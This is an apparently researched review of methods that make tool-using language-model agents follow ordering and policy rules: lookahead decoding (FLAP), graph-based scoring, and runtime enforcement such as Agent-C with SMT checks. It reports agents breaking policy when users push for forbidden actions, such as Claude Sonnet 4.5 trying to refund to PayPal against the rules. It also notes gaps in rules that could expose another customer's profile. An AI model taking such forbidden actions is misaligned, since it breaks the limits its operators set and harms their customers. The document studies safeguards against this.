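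$$Q(e,a)=\gamma\,[\,p_a V(e')+(1-p_a)V(e)\,]$$

Here $e$ is the information the agent has, such as an airport code, and $e'$ is what it will have if call $a$ succeeds, which happens with probability $p_a$. $V$ is the value of the best course of action from that point. It is 1 when the agent has everything the goal tool needs, and −1 when no further call is possible. The factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so the value falls with each additional call. (The full method also reduces the value of routes that rely on uncertain arrows in the graph.)

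Suppose the agent has called `GetAirports`, every call succeeds and $\gamma$ is 0.9. It needs four more calls before it can order the flight: `FindFlight`, `Confirm`, `CreateTrip` and `GetPayInfo`. The value of calling `FindFlight` next is therefore 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. But `CreateTrip` also accepts a car ID, so `FindRentalCar` leads to `OrderTrip` in the same number of calls and has the same value. Searching the graph alone doesn't show that the user wants a flight.

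The researchers tested three ways of estimating these values against a simpler method that ranked tools by their relevance in the same graph. Two of the estimates used only the graph and had a similar weakness. They did worse than the simple ranking because they could not distinguish a correct call from a call to the same tool with the wrong argument. The third came from a language model that received the graph's values along with the conversation and the actual arguments. It beat the simple ranking in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 8.3 percentage points.

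## Does lookahead search produce better plans?

Lookahead search makes agents follow ordering rules much more often, but it does less to improve their choice of tools. In FLAP's main experiment, lookahead cut Mistral-7B's share of out-of-order calls from 40.3% to between 3.6% and 7.7%. The plans still needed at least two corrections each on average. Roy and colleagues did not compare FLAP with a simple mask on the permitted set, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from looking ahead.

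### The FLAP experiment

Roy and colleagues built a test covering four areas of customer service: trips, insurance, banking, and restaurants and rides. It has 64 tools and 13 written workflows, one for each type of request, such as booking a hotel or canceling a bank transaction. Existing test sets did not suit their purpose. STAR, for example, has only ten dependencies among 25 tools, while the trip area of the new test has 13 dependencies among 13 tools.

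Another language model, Falcon-40B, wrote 20 versions of each type of request, for a total of 260. The researchers checked them by hand and discarded any that asked for something else. For each request, the tested model received the tool descriptions and workflows and wrote a complete plan. The researchers compared this with a correct plan, which had 6.84 calls on average. The main measures were:

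| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Edits | Calls to add or delete so that the plan contains the same calls as the correct one |
| Calls out of order | The share of calls made before the calls they depend on |
| Steps out of order | The same for steps of the written workflow |
| Hallucinated calls | The share of calls to tools that are not in the list |

A call evidently counts as out of order even if its prerequisite never appears in the plan. When a user asked for a flight from Boston to San Francisco, Mistral-7B with ordinary decoding planned three calls: `FindFlight`, `Confirm` and `OrderTrip`. `FindFlight` and `OrderTrip` are out of order because the agent has no airport code for the first and no trip or payment details for the second. The plan also needs three edits to add the missing calls. With FLAP, the same model wrote all six calls in the right order.

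### Plans without constraints

Roy and colleagues first tested ten open-weight models from 2023 with greedy decoding. Between 22.6% and 49.6% of calls were out of order, depending on the model and prompt. Most models followed the workflows better when they wrote a thought before each call, but many also invented more tools. For Falcon-7B, the share of hallucinated calls rose from 6.1% to 19.0%.

ToolAlpaca had the highest share of out-of-order calls, even though it had been trained to use tools. It also made up tool names from phrases in the workflow. For the step "Suggest cars to the customer", it called `SuggestCars` instead of the real tool, `FindRentalCar`.

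### Results with FLAP

The next table compares FLAP with ordinary decoding when the prompt contained all the workflows in a domain, so the model had to find the relevant one. All the models wrote thoughts. The ranges for FLAP cover four versions of its score.

| Model and decoding | Calls per plan | Edits per plan | Calls out of order | Steps out of order | Hallucinated calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
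| Mistral-7B, greedy | 4.8 | 2.8 | 40.3% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, beam search | 3.8 | 3.0 | 38.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, top-p sampling | 5.9 | 3.0 | 34.3% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B, FLAP | 6.1–6.7 | 2.0–2.5 | 3.6–7.7% | 5.1–6.5% | 0.0% |
| MPT-7B, greedy | 16.1 | 12.4 | 29.6% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| MPT-7B, beam search | 9.9 | 7.7 | 41.0% | 13.9% | 3.0% |
| MPT-7B, top-p sampling | 12.4 | 9.5 | 31.7% | 13.8% | 4.0% |
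| MPT-7B, FLAP | 9.4–10.4 | 5.0–5.6 | 1.3–2.1% | 4.3–6.3% | 0.0% |

Mistral's main weakness was making only one call for steps that needed several. With FLAP, it wrote longer plans that included more of the necessary calls, but the share of workflow steps out of order rose by two to three percentage points. Roy and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because short plans had kept that error rate low.

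MPT had the opposite problem and often repeated the same calls in a loop, suggesting flights, hotels, cars and insurance discounts. More than a third of its calls were repeats. FLAP reduced this to between 1.0% and 3.6%, partly by giving repeated tools a score of zero. But MPT still generated about ten calls where seven were enough, and its plans needed at least five edits.

A program could also read every plan FLAP produced, compared with 99.6% of Mistral's plans and 97.7% of MPT's under greedy decoding. When the prompt contained only the relevant workflow, the results were similar, except that with Mistral, three of the four versions of FLAP had the same hallucination rate as greedy decoding, 1.0%.

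The improvement in order is far too large to be due to chance, but the change in edits is less certain. For Mistral, the full version of FLAP reduced edits from 2.80 to 2.49 per plan, a difference that variation between plans could explain. The best version reduced them to 2.01, a clearer improvement. The 260 requests are also variations on only 13 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 260 independent requests would.

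### Why ordinary beam search did not help

Beam search looks for text to which the model assigns a high probability. If the model tends to skip the airport lookup, beam search can find an even more probable plan that also skips it. Mistral's plans became shorter with beam search, and the share of out-of-order calls hardly changed. MPT's plans had fewer repeats, partly because the researchers prevented beam search from repeating any sequence of ten tokens. But more of its calls were out of order, and 29% of its plans had an unreadable format.

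The comparison was not quite even, because beam search kept three partial texts while FLAP considered ten candidates for every token and generated a continuation for each. A wider beam would have explored more plans, but still without any information about which calls the rules allowed.

Li and Zhang (2026), in *DiG-Plan*, attribute part of the problem to "early commitment". A model that writes from left to right chooses the first tool before it has worked out the rest of the plan, and that choice influences everything after it. In one example, a user wanted to summarize an article, generate an image and check whether the image contained a playground. The model began with a tool that turns one image into another, although there was no image yet. It then chose a document tool for the playground check, which required a tool for answering questions about images.

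Li and Zhang's alternative uses a diffusion language model, which fills in and revises the whole text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The diffusion model proposes sets of tools, and an ordinary model works out the dependencies between them. On 334 tasks that required several tools, this method had an F1 score of 0.708 for its choice of tools, compared with 0.625 for beam search with an ordinary model. F1 penalizes both missing and unnecessary tools and has a maximum of 1. The two methods used different models to propose tools, so the order of writing may not explain the whole difference.

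Li and Zhang also report a much bigger difference on an artificial task with 23 tools. Ten proposals from a diffusion-style model covered 94% of the correct tools, compared with 32% for a left-to-right model. But the best of the left-to-right model's ten proposals scored exactly the same as its first, and the results table labels the method "greedy". This suggests that all ten were identical. On the realistic tasks, where the left-to-right model's proposals did vary, they covered 73% of the correct tools, close to the diffusion model's 76%.

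### What each part of the score contributed

FLAP adds four scores, for the workflow step, the call, the user's request, and the match between thought and tool. Roy and colleagues tested the full version and three versions that each left out one part. The percentages below show how much was out of order when the prompt contained all the workflows.

| Version | MPT-7B calls | MPT-7B steps | Mistral-7B calls | Mistral-7B steps |
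|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 2.1% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| Without the workflow step | 1.3% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| Without the user's request | 1.6% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| Without the thought–tool match | 1.3% | 6.1% | 3.6% | 6.5% |

The full version had the highest share of out-of-order calls for both models. A likely reason is that gains in some of the score's four parts can offset losses in others. An early call loses 0.9 points because the tool isn't permitted, but it can recover them through the other parts. Versions with fewer parts give it less opportunity to do so.

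As Roy and colleagues intended, the workflow score reduced how often MPT's steps were out of order. It had little effect on Mistral, perhaps because Mistral already followed workflows well. The thought–tool match mainly made the plans more coherent to read. Without it, Mistral had its lowest share of out-of-order calls and its fewest edits, but some of its thoughts didn't fit the calls that followed.

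All four versions kept the score for permitted calls, which probably matters most for order, so the experiment doesn't show how well lookahead would work without that score.

Raising the weight $\lambda$ for the whole score, which cut Mistral's out-of-order calls from 31% to 3% in the tuning experiment described earlier, had a smaller and less regular effect on edits. Edits fell from 2.86 per plan to 2.17 at a weight of 0.3, rose to 2.55 at 0.5 and ended at 2.19. Steps out of order increased from 3.15% to 6.92%. The 65 requests used for tuning were also part of the final test, which may have made the results look slightly better.

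### Small models with FLAP and large models without it

Roy and colleagues conclude that FLAP lets models with 7 billion parameters compete with models of 30 to 40 billion. The smaller models were much better at putting calls in the right order. With greedy decoding, MPT-30B put 32.5% of its calls out of order, and Falcon-40B put 36.4%.

The results for the choice of calls depend on the model. Mistral-7B's plans needed 2.0 to 2.5 edits each with FLAP, slightly fewer than the 2.7 for MPT-30B without it. But Mistral-7B's plans needed only 2.8 edits without FLAP, so the model was already competitive. MPT-7B's plans with FLAP needed about as many edits as Falcon-40B's (5.4) and twice as many as MPT-30B's. The researchers did not run FLAP on the larger models because of the cost, so it's unknown how much those models would have improved.

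### Would a mask have worked as well?

FLAP's soft score left an out-of-order call rate of 1.3% to 7.7%. A mask on the permitted set would have reduced this rate to zero, because Roy and colleagues used the same dependency graph to guide the decoder and to count its mistakes.

Any advantage of lookahead would have to come from better choices among the permitted calls or from thoughts that match the calls. The experiment can't show whether lookahead has either advantage, because every baseline let the model call any tool at any time. A fair test would compare a mask alone, lookahead alone and the two together.

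Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *GRAFT* that putting tools in a permitted order is not enough to make a plan correct. They tested several planning methods on four sets of tasks, each with a graph showing which tools may follow which. The table shows the results with Mistral-7B. The first figure in each cell is the share of plans that matched the correct one exactly, and the second is the share of moves between tools that the graph allowed.

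| Method | HuggingFace | Multimedia | UltraTool | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 8% / 67% | 16% / 64% | 5% / 47% | 15% / 37% |
| Beam search over the graph | 13% / 84% | 29% / 91% | 15% / 72% | 13% / 51% |
| GNN4Plan | 12% / 100% | 34% / 100% | 15% / 100% | 7% / 100% |
| ToolGen | 60% / 98% | 68% / 99% | 62% / 94% | 35% / 33% |
| GRAFT | 63% / 100% | 74% / 99% | 66% / 96% | 43% / 40% |

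GNN4Plan can choose only tools that the graph allows next, so all its moves were permitted, but at most 34% of its plans were correct. It did worse than prompting alone on ToolBench. Beam search over the graph, with a language model scoring the options, got similar results on most of the tasks but made more forbidden moves.

ToolGen and GRAFT did much better because they trained the model on examples of correct plans. GRAFT also trains the model to predict which tools can follow each other. ToolGen gets information about dependencies only from the examples, but it still made permitted moves at least 94% of the time on the first three sets of tasks.

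These results don't settle the question for FLAP. GNN4Plan selects tools with a separate trained network rather than by masking the language model's output. It also requires each tool to connect directly in the graph to the one before it, whereas FLAP allows unrelated calls in between as long as all the prerequisites have come first.

### Limits of the FLAP test

The model wrote each plan in full before any tool ran, so it never had to respond to a failed search or a user who changed their mind. The calls also had no arguments, so a plan could contain `FindFlight` in the right place even if the agent would have searched for the wrong city.

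Each request had exactly one correct plan, although the dependency graph often allows several orders. The tools could fulfil every request, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would recognize one it couldn't handle. Roy and colleagues suggest adding a "cannot help" workflow for such cases.

The published lists of tools and plans also contradict each other, though in only one of the 13 workflows. `OrderInsurance` requires payment information, but the correct plan for buying insurance never collects it. If the test used these lists, it would have counted the correct plan as having a call out of order, and a plan that followed the graph would have needed an edit.

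More important, the models date from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer ones. Current models might need less help with order, particularly when the prompt states it clearly.

Some later researchers have tried to make agents follow workflows without changing how the model chooses tokens. *COVENANT*, for example, used a controller to supervise the agent and reduced the rate of failures to follow a workflow by 62.75%. It was tested on different tasks from FLAP, so the two results can't be compared directly.

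### Looking ahead by whole actions

FLAP looks ahead at every token. Predictive-Decoding, the method from *Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, does so once for each action. This suits agents because a model can choose an action that seems natural at the time but doesn't serve the goal. For example, an agent asked to put salt on a steak may find a spice bottle on the shelf and shake that over the steak instead.

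At each step, the model writes $K$ possible continuations, each several actions long. The program chooses continuation $k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{P_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{P_j/\tau}}$$

where $P_k$ is the probability that the model assigns to the continuation. A smaller $\tau$ makes the program favor the most probable continuation more strongly. The agent carries out only the first action of the chosen continuation, observes the result and repeats the process.

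In 2024, the researchers tested this on AlfWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and on a set of planning puzzles called PDDL. In the table, "Act" is an agent that chooses actions without written reasoning, and "ReAct" adds the reasoning.

| Model and method | AlfWorld tasks solved | PDDL tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Act | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5, ReAct | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| GPT-3.5, Predictive-Decoding | 14.9% | 11.7% |
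| Llama 3.1 70B, Act | 19.4% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ReAct | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Predictive-Decoding | 44.0% | 38.3% |

Success more than doubled for both models on AlfWorld. The gain for Llama on PDDL was much smaller.

The researchers also compared the same score with and without lookahead, which the FLAP experiment did not do. The score measured how closely the agent's latest observation resembled the goal. GPT-3.5 solved 7.5% of AlfWorld tasks when the program scored only the immediate result of an action and 13.4% when it looked six steps ahead. On PDDL, success rose from 6.7% to 8.3%. This is better evidence that lookahead itself can improve an agent's choices, though the comparison didn't involve rules about tool order.

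One reason is that unfinished work is hard to judge. When GPT-3.5 rated partly completed AlfWorld tasks, its ratings correlated only 0.13 with human ratings. The correlation rose to 0.29, which is still weak, when the model was also given three further steps.

Beam search was more competitive here than in the FLAP test. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it solved 78.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while Predictive-Decoding solved 78.5%. A probable solution to these problems is often correct, so searching for more probable text helps. A company's own rules about the order of steps may not affect the model's probabilities much, which would explain why the same kind of search failed in FLAP. The agent experiments did not include beam search.

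Later methods refine how the program scores a continuation. *φ-Decoding* (2025) uses the change in its probability and how it compares with groups of similar continuations, while *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) aims to give such scores a more principled basis. Neither adds rules about which tools may come first. *Lookahead-R* (2026) uses lookahead to select tools from a large collection. It predicts the result of calling each tool with a trained model and searches for a good sequence within a limited budget. A survey, *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), describes the trend as a move from "generate once and execute" to "search, verify, and then commit".

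### Combining the graph with a language model

*ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* tested whether a dependency graph can identify the best next action, not just a permitted one. The researchers used 214 tasks from ToolComp, whose questions each require several tools, and 100 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. They ran each method with Ministral 3 8B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives the average share of tasks solved.

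| Method | ToolComp | τ²-bench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without help | 67.5% | 59.7% | 63.6% |
| Reflexion (the agent reflects on earlier outcomes) | 64.3% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Tools ranked by description, no graph | 65.8% | 56.0% | 60.9% |
| Tools ranked by relevance in the graph | 66.1% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Values calculated from the graph | 67.0% | 52.9% | 59.9% |
| Values from a small network trained on those calculations | 65.2% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
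| Values from a language model that also sees the graph | 73.2% | 68.7% | 71.0% |

The language-model scorer beat the graph ranking by an average of 8.3 percentage points, and by at least 5.6 points in every combination of model and benchmark. Unlike the other graph methods, this scorer had access to each call's arguments.

The values calculated from the graph alone did worse than the simple ranking, mostly because of large losses on τ²-bench. Neither method takes arguments into account, so that limitation can't fully explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the calculation favors tools that make many other calls possible, whether or not those calls help with the request, and that looking several steps ahead compounds this error.

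The agent received the scores as written advice and made the final decision itself. Unlike FLAP, the method therefore doesn't need access to the model's token probabilities, but the agent can ignore the advice and make an out-of-order call.

The study has a gap similar to FLAP's. The researchers never tested the language-model scorer without the graph, so some or most of the gain may have come from a second model reviewing the options. The scorer was always Gemma 4 31B, which is much larger than Ministral 3 8B. The biggest improvement, 16 points over the graph ranking, came when Gemma scored options for Ministral on τ²-bench. Each result also comes from a single run.

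Further tests on τ²-bench suggest that the number of proposed actions matters more than the detail of the graph. Agents solved 61.1% of tasks with one proposed action per decision, 66.4% with four, and 64.7% with eight. Removing the weaker half of the graph's connections lowered success by only 2.5 points.

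## Can the order be enforced while the agent is acting?

Yes, a program can check each call just before it runs, using the results of earlier calls and the company's stored data, and refuse any that would break a rule. Agent-C, a system from December 2025, does this as the model writes. No agent that used it broke a rule in its creators' tests, which follows from the design because the system blocks calls that would break one. The design doesn't guarantee that agents complete more tasks, but the measured gains so far range from under two percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks to about 35 for a small open-weight model on retail tasks.

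### Why tool names are not enough

FLAP plans before any tool runs, so its ordering rules can refer only to tool names. An agent that talks to a customer gets a result after each call, and the next call may depend on that result.

Suppose a shop requires its agent to identify the customer before opening an order. With a permitted set, the agent could call `get_order_details` as soon as it had called `find_user_id_by_email`, even if that lookup failed or returned Ethan's ID when the order is Sofia's. To catch the wrong customer, the program has to compare the lookup's output with the order's owner in the shop's database.

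### A forerunner from 2023

*Formally Specifying the High-Level Behavior of LLM-Based Agents* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier way to enforce order during generation. A developer lists the kinds of steps an agent can take and connects them with the words "next", "until" and "or". For a ReAct agent, the rule requires a question, then a repeating cycle of thought, action, action input and observation until a final thought, then an answer. A program turns this rule into a finite-state machine and uses it to check the model's text in chunks.

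If the model writes `[Thought]` where the rule requires `[Action]`, the program deletes the text from the error onward. It then adds the opening characters that all the permitted labels share, and the model continues from there. The program writes the whole label if `[Action]` is the only option, but only the opening bracket if `[Thought]` is also allowed.

This method works with models available only through a provider's interface, because it needs only the generated text, not the token probabilities. But the ReAct rule constrains the order of step types, not of individual tool calls, so it would not stop an agent from calling `OrderTrip` before `CreateTrip`. Crouse and colleagues ran all their agents under the monitor to compare agent designs, so their results don't show how much the monitor helped.

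### Agent-C's record and rules

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which keeps a trace of every call the agent has made. Each entry contains the tool, its arguments, its output and any relevant stored data as it stood just before the call. The tools' developers supply small read-only functions that fetch this data, such as one that returns the owner of an order.

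Developers write the rules in a special-purpose language with five basic forms:

| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `Before` | Whenever the agent calls one tool, it has already called another | Open a file before reading it |
| `After` | Whenever the agent calls one tool, it later calls another | Close a file after opening it |
| `Seq` | The agent makes two particular calls, in order, at some point | Use a resource, then dispose of it |
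| `Forall` | Every call to a tool meets a condition | Never delete the `/root` folder |
| `Exists` | At least one call to a tool meets a condition | Create the resource with ID 456 |

An agent that never reads a file satisfies the `Before` rule, but a `Seq` rule requires both calls to happen. Developers can combine rules with "and", "or" and "not", and add conditions that connect two calls, such as requiring both to refer to the same file.

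Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic. If $T_t$ is the tool called at step $t$, a rule that $P'$ must come before $P$ becomes

$$\forall t\,\big[(T_t=P\wedge\varphi_1)\Rightarrow\exists t'<t\;(T_{t'}=P'\wedge\varphi_2)\big]$$

The condition $\varphi_1$ determines which calls to $P$ the rule covers. The condition $\varphi_2$ determines which earlier calls to $P'$ count, and it can refer to their outputs and to stored data. An `After` rule can't refer to the output of the later call, because that output doesn't exist yet. A failed attempt to close a file would therefore still satisfy the rule.

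### The authentication rule, step by step

The shop's rule is a `Before` rule, with `get_order_details` as $P$ and `find_user_id_by_email` as $P'$. It covers every order, so $\varphi_1$ is simply "true". For an order $o$ and an earlier lookup $f$, the second condition is

$$\mathrm{output}(f)\neq\text{error}\;\wedge\;\mathrm{owner}(o)=\mathrm{output}(f)\;\wedge\;\mathrm{exists}(o)$$

Suppose the customer asks about order 17, which belongs to Sofia. The table compares this rule with a permitted set based only on tool names.

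| Earlier lookup | Permitted set of names | Agent-C's rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Blocks the call | Blocks the call |
| Returned "user not found" | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Returned Ethan's ID | Allows it | Blocks it, because the order is Sofia's |
| Returned Sofia's ID | Allows it | Allows it |

The shop also accepts a name and zip code as identification, so the full set of rules includes an alternative version for that lookup.

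### How the solver checks a call

Before a call runs, Agent-C adds it to the trace and combines the trace and the rules into one logical formula. It passes the formula to Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. SMT solvers determine whether any values can make a formula true, including formulas about numbers and text.

Because the agent hasn't finished, the solver looks for some continuation of the trace that would satisfy every rule. If $\tau$ is the trace and $\Psi$ the rules, the trace is compliant when

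$$[\![\tau]\!]\wedge[\![\Psi]\!]\ \text{ is satisfiable}$$

where the double brackets stand for translation into logic. Opening a file passes this test because the agent can still close it later. Reading a file that the agent never opened fails, because nothing the agent does afterward can change the order of those calls.

When the model ends with ordinary text instead of a call, Agent-C adds an "end" event and checks again. No call can follow that event, so a file still open at that point breaks the `After` rule.

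The solver checks only for what is logically possible, so it would let the agent open a file even if the tool for closing files were out of service. The agent would then be stuck, as in the earlier example where it must either order or cancel a trip but can do neither.

### Backtracking and reprompting

With an open-weight model, Agent-C controls generation as follows:

1. The model writes a tool name.
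2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If a value has the wrong data type, the program deletes that argument and the model writes another.
3. When the call is complete, the program fetches the stored data it needs and runs the solver.
4. If the call is compliant, it runs. If not, the program deletes it back to the tool name, and the model tries again with a penalty against repeating the violation.

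Backtracking means deleting tokens and continuing from an earlier point. Agent-C checks a call after its arguments are generated, unlike a mask on the set of permitted tools. It needs the arguments because a customer may be entitled to see order 17 but not order 18, and the tool name is the same for both.

Commercial providers generally don't reveal the probability of every possible token, so Agent-C can't backtrack with their models. Instead, it uses reprompting: it lets the model write a full response, checks the call and, if the call fails, discards it and sends the entire prompt again. This enforces the same rules, but it isn't constrained decoding in the sense used so far because it only checks finished calls. All the results for Claude and GPT-5 below used reprompting.

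Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B. Token counts are averages for each time the system ran the agent.

| | Retail, backtracking | Retail, reprompting | Airline, backtracking | Airline, reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed within the rules | 42.1% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Input tokens | 4,156 | 5,437 | 3,885 | 6,522 |
| Output tokens | 359 | 600 | 415 | 899 |
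| Rejected tokens | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

Backtracking discards much less text because it keeps everything before the faulty part of the call. It also completed more tasks, though the difference on airline tasks was little more than one task in 50. Both methods had 100% conformance.

#### When the retries run out

Each method allows a limited number of attempts. If none produces a compliant call, Agent-C substitutes a call to `emit_error`, a tool that only returns a message about what may have gone wrong. The agent then continues with that message in its prompt.

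Rejecting a call can be enough to correct the agent. In one retail task, Qwen3-8B tried to open an order without first identifying the customer. Agent-C rejected the call, and in the next round the model looked up the customer by name and zip code, then completed the exchange.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C is sound. If the trace $\tau$ complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a call $c$, the trace still complies after the addition of $c$:

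$$\tau\vdash\Psi\ \text{ and Agent-C returns } c\ \Rightarrow\ (\tau::c)\vdash\Psi$$

The proof is that Agent-C returns an ordinary call only after the solver has approved it, and `emit_error` can't break a rule because no rule mentions it.

By a further theorem, every run that ends normally satisfies all the rules. However, a run can also end with an error. If the model stops while a file is still open, Agent-C records that the run may have left something undone, but it can't make the agent close the file. Agent-C therefore prevents violations of `Before` rules but can only detect unmet `After` rules.

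#### Stored data must not change

The guarantee assumes that no other program changes the stored data while Agent-C is working. Suppose a rule lets the agent cancel only pending orders. If the warehouse ships an order just after the check, the agent could still cancel it. To prevent this, a developer would have to lock the order or have the cancellation tool check its status again.

#### The rules must be right

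The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the rules match the company's policy. The retail policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues translate this into a rule that accepts the original method or any payment ID containing the text "gift_card". As written, the rule doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so another rule or the refund tool would have to check this.

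Language models can write the rules, but they make similar mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a set from the retail policy, and Qwen3-8B scored the same with it as with the handwritten set, with 100% conformance and 42.1% of tasks completed. Kamath and colleagues consider both versions of the rule for opening a customer's profile correct. But only the handwritten version requires the profile to belong to the person the agent identified. Under Claude's rule alone, a customer could identify themselves and then see someone else's profile. The test used only ordinary requests, which were unlikely to expose this gap.

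### Results on ordinary requests

The main experiments used the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer, and the researchers ran the experiments three times. They compared Agent-C with two other safeguards:

- *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a system of handwritten rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule might require the user's confirmation when a payment exceeds a certain amount.
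- *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced a language model that reads a policy in ordinary English and judges whether another model's output follows it.

In the next table, the first figure in each cell is conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. The second is utility, the share it completed without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | No safeguard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
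|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5% / 11.3% | 69.2% / 7.2% | 85.8% / 29.4% | 100% / 42.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, retail | 31.4% / 17.5% | 79.8% / 8.4% | 85.2% / 32.0% | 100% / 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% / 25.5% | 77.1% / 9.6% | 84.1% / 37.4% | 100% / 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% / 76.5% | – | – | 100% / 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% / 71.0% | – | – | 100% / 73.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7% / 12.0% | 65.8% / 16.8% | 65.3% / 26.7% | 100% / 39.3% |
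| Qwen3-14B, airline | 30.7% / 14.7% | 74.7% / 24.0% | 73.3% / 34.0% | 100% / 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% / 17.3% | 69.4% / 17.0% | 79.3% / 38.7% | 100% / 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% / 42.0% | – | – | 100% / 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% / 38.0% | – | – | 100% / 42.8% |

The Qwen models gained the most. Claude and GPT-5 already followed the retail rules in more than 90% of tasks, which left less to correct. Claude's gain on the airline tasks was less than one task in 50.

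AgentSpec did better than Agent-C in one case, Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, where its utility was 38.7% and Agent-C's was 35.8%. That is a difference of between one and two tasks, so it may be chance, but it suggests that stricter enforcement doesn't always help an agent finish. On the retail tasks, models with DynaGuard had lower utility than models with no safeguard. In one example, DynaGuard rejected many calls but still let the agent open an order for a customer it had not identified.

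AgentSpec's lower conformance is partly due to limits on what its rules can express. According to Kamath and colleagues, the rules can't refer to stored data. In one test, an agent under AgentSpec identified a customer correctly and then tried to open another person's order.

They also found that AgentSpec failed to ensure identification came first. But *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentSpec's rules can use earlier calls and their results. In one of the paper's tasks, AgentSpec correctly blocked a software installation until a required check had returned a result. Some of its failures on τ-bench may therefore have come from how the researchers wrote the rules for that benchmark.

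### Results when the user tries to break the rules

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as canceling someone else's reservation. "Harm" is the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule and carried out the forbidden request. With Agent-C, every model had 100% conformance and no harm. The table shows conformance, then harm, for the alternatives.

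| Model and tasks | No safeguard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 52.9% / 17.6% | 66.3% / 13.9% | 82.4% / 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, retail | 60.4% / 22.9% | 66.2% / 11.8% | 84.3% / 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 70.6% / 13.7% | 66.7% / 19.6% | 98.0% / 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 23.5% / 29.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5, retail | 70.6% / 3.9% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 62.1% / 15.0% | 72.1% / 6.0% | 85.7% / 14.3% |
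| Qwen3-14B, airline | 74.5% / 13.7% | 100% / 0% | 87.5% / 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 84.3% / 5.9% | 90.2% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 47.1% / 11.8% | – | – |
| GPT-5, airline | 78.4% / 2.0% | – | – |

Claude followed the retail rules in only four of the 17 tasks, fewer than any Qwen model. In one violation, it tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account, although the prompt required refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Weaker models may look safer here because they fail before they can break a rule.

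With 17 tasks, each one counts for almost six percentage points, so small differences mean little. Some AgentSpec figures, such as 85.7% and 87.5%, aren't possible with 17 tasks, which suggests that some runs are missing.

### Why perfect conformance is not an experimental finding

Agent-C doesn't run a call that breaks its rules. If the researchers score conformance with the same rules, Agent-C should reach 100% with any model, whether Qwen3-8B or GPT-5. The experiment confirms that the software works, but it doesn't show that the models follow policy better. An agent that refused every request would also reach 100% in most tasks.

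Enforcing the rules doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete its task, because they don't specify which permitted call to make. After a refused call, the agent might find the right next step, repeat its mistake or give up. The result depends on the model, the task and the error message.

Part of the gain in utility comes from its definition, which counts a task only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule. Without a safeguard, Qwen3-32B therefore couldn't have scored above 37.7% on retail tasks, however many it finished. With Agent-C it reached 53.3%. At least 15.6 points of that score must come from tasks that the model finished properly with Agent-C but would have broken a rule on without it.

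### Later versions and newer models

A later version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, covers the same models. Its abstract reports that with Agent-C, utility across the ordinary tasks rises from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. These figures agree with the tables above and replace higher ones in the original abstract. Both abstracts give Claude's conformance without Agent-C as 77.4%, an average over the ordinary and adversarial tasks combined.

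No one appears to have tested Agent-C on models from 2026. Anand and colleagues write that they left it out of their comparison because its code was not available, although the Agent-C paper gives an address for the code. Researchers have tested newer models with related systems instead.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) replaces the solver with finite-state machines. The program keeps a small machine for each rule and updates it after every call, so it doesn't need one enormous machine that covers all the tools. Like Agent-C, the system allows a call while an obligation is pending and blocks it only if no continuation could satisfy the rule. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy, 2026) uses similar rules both to block calls and to train the model.

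#### Checking the plan before acting

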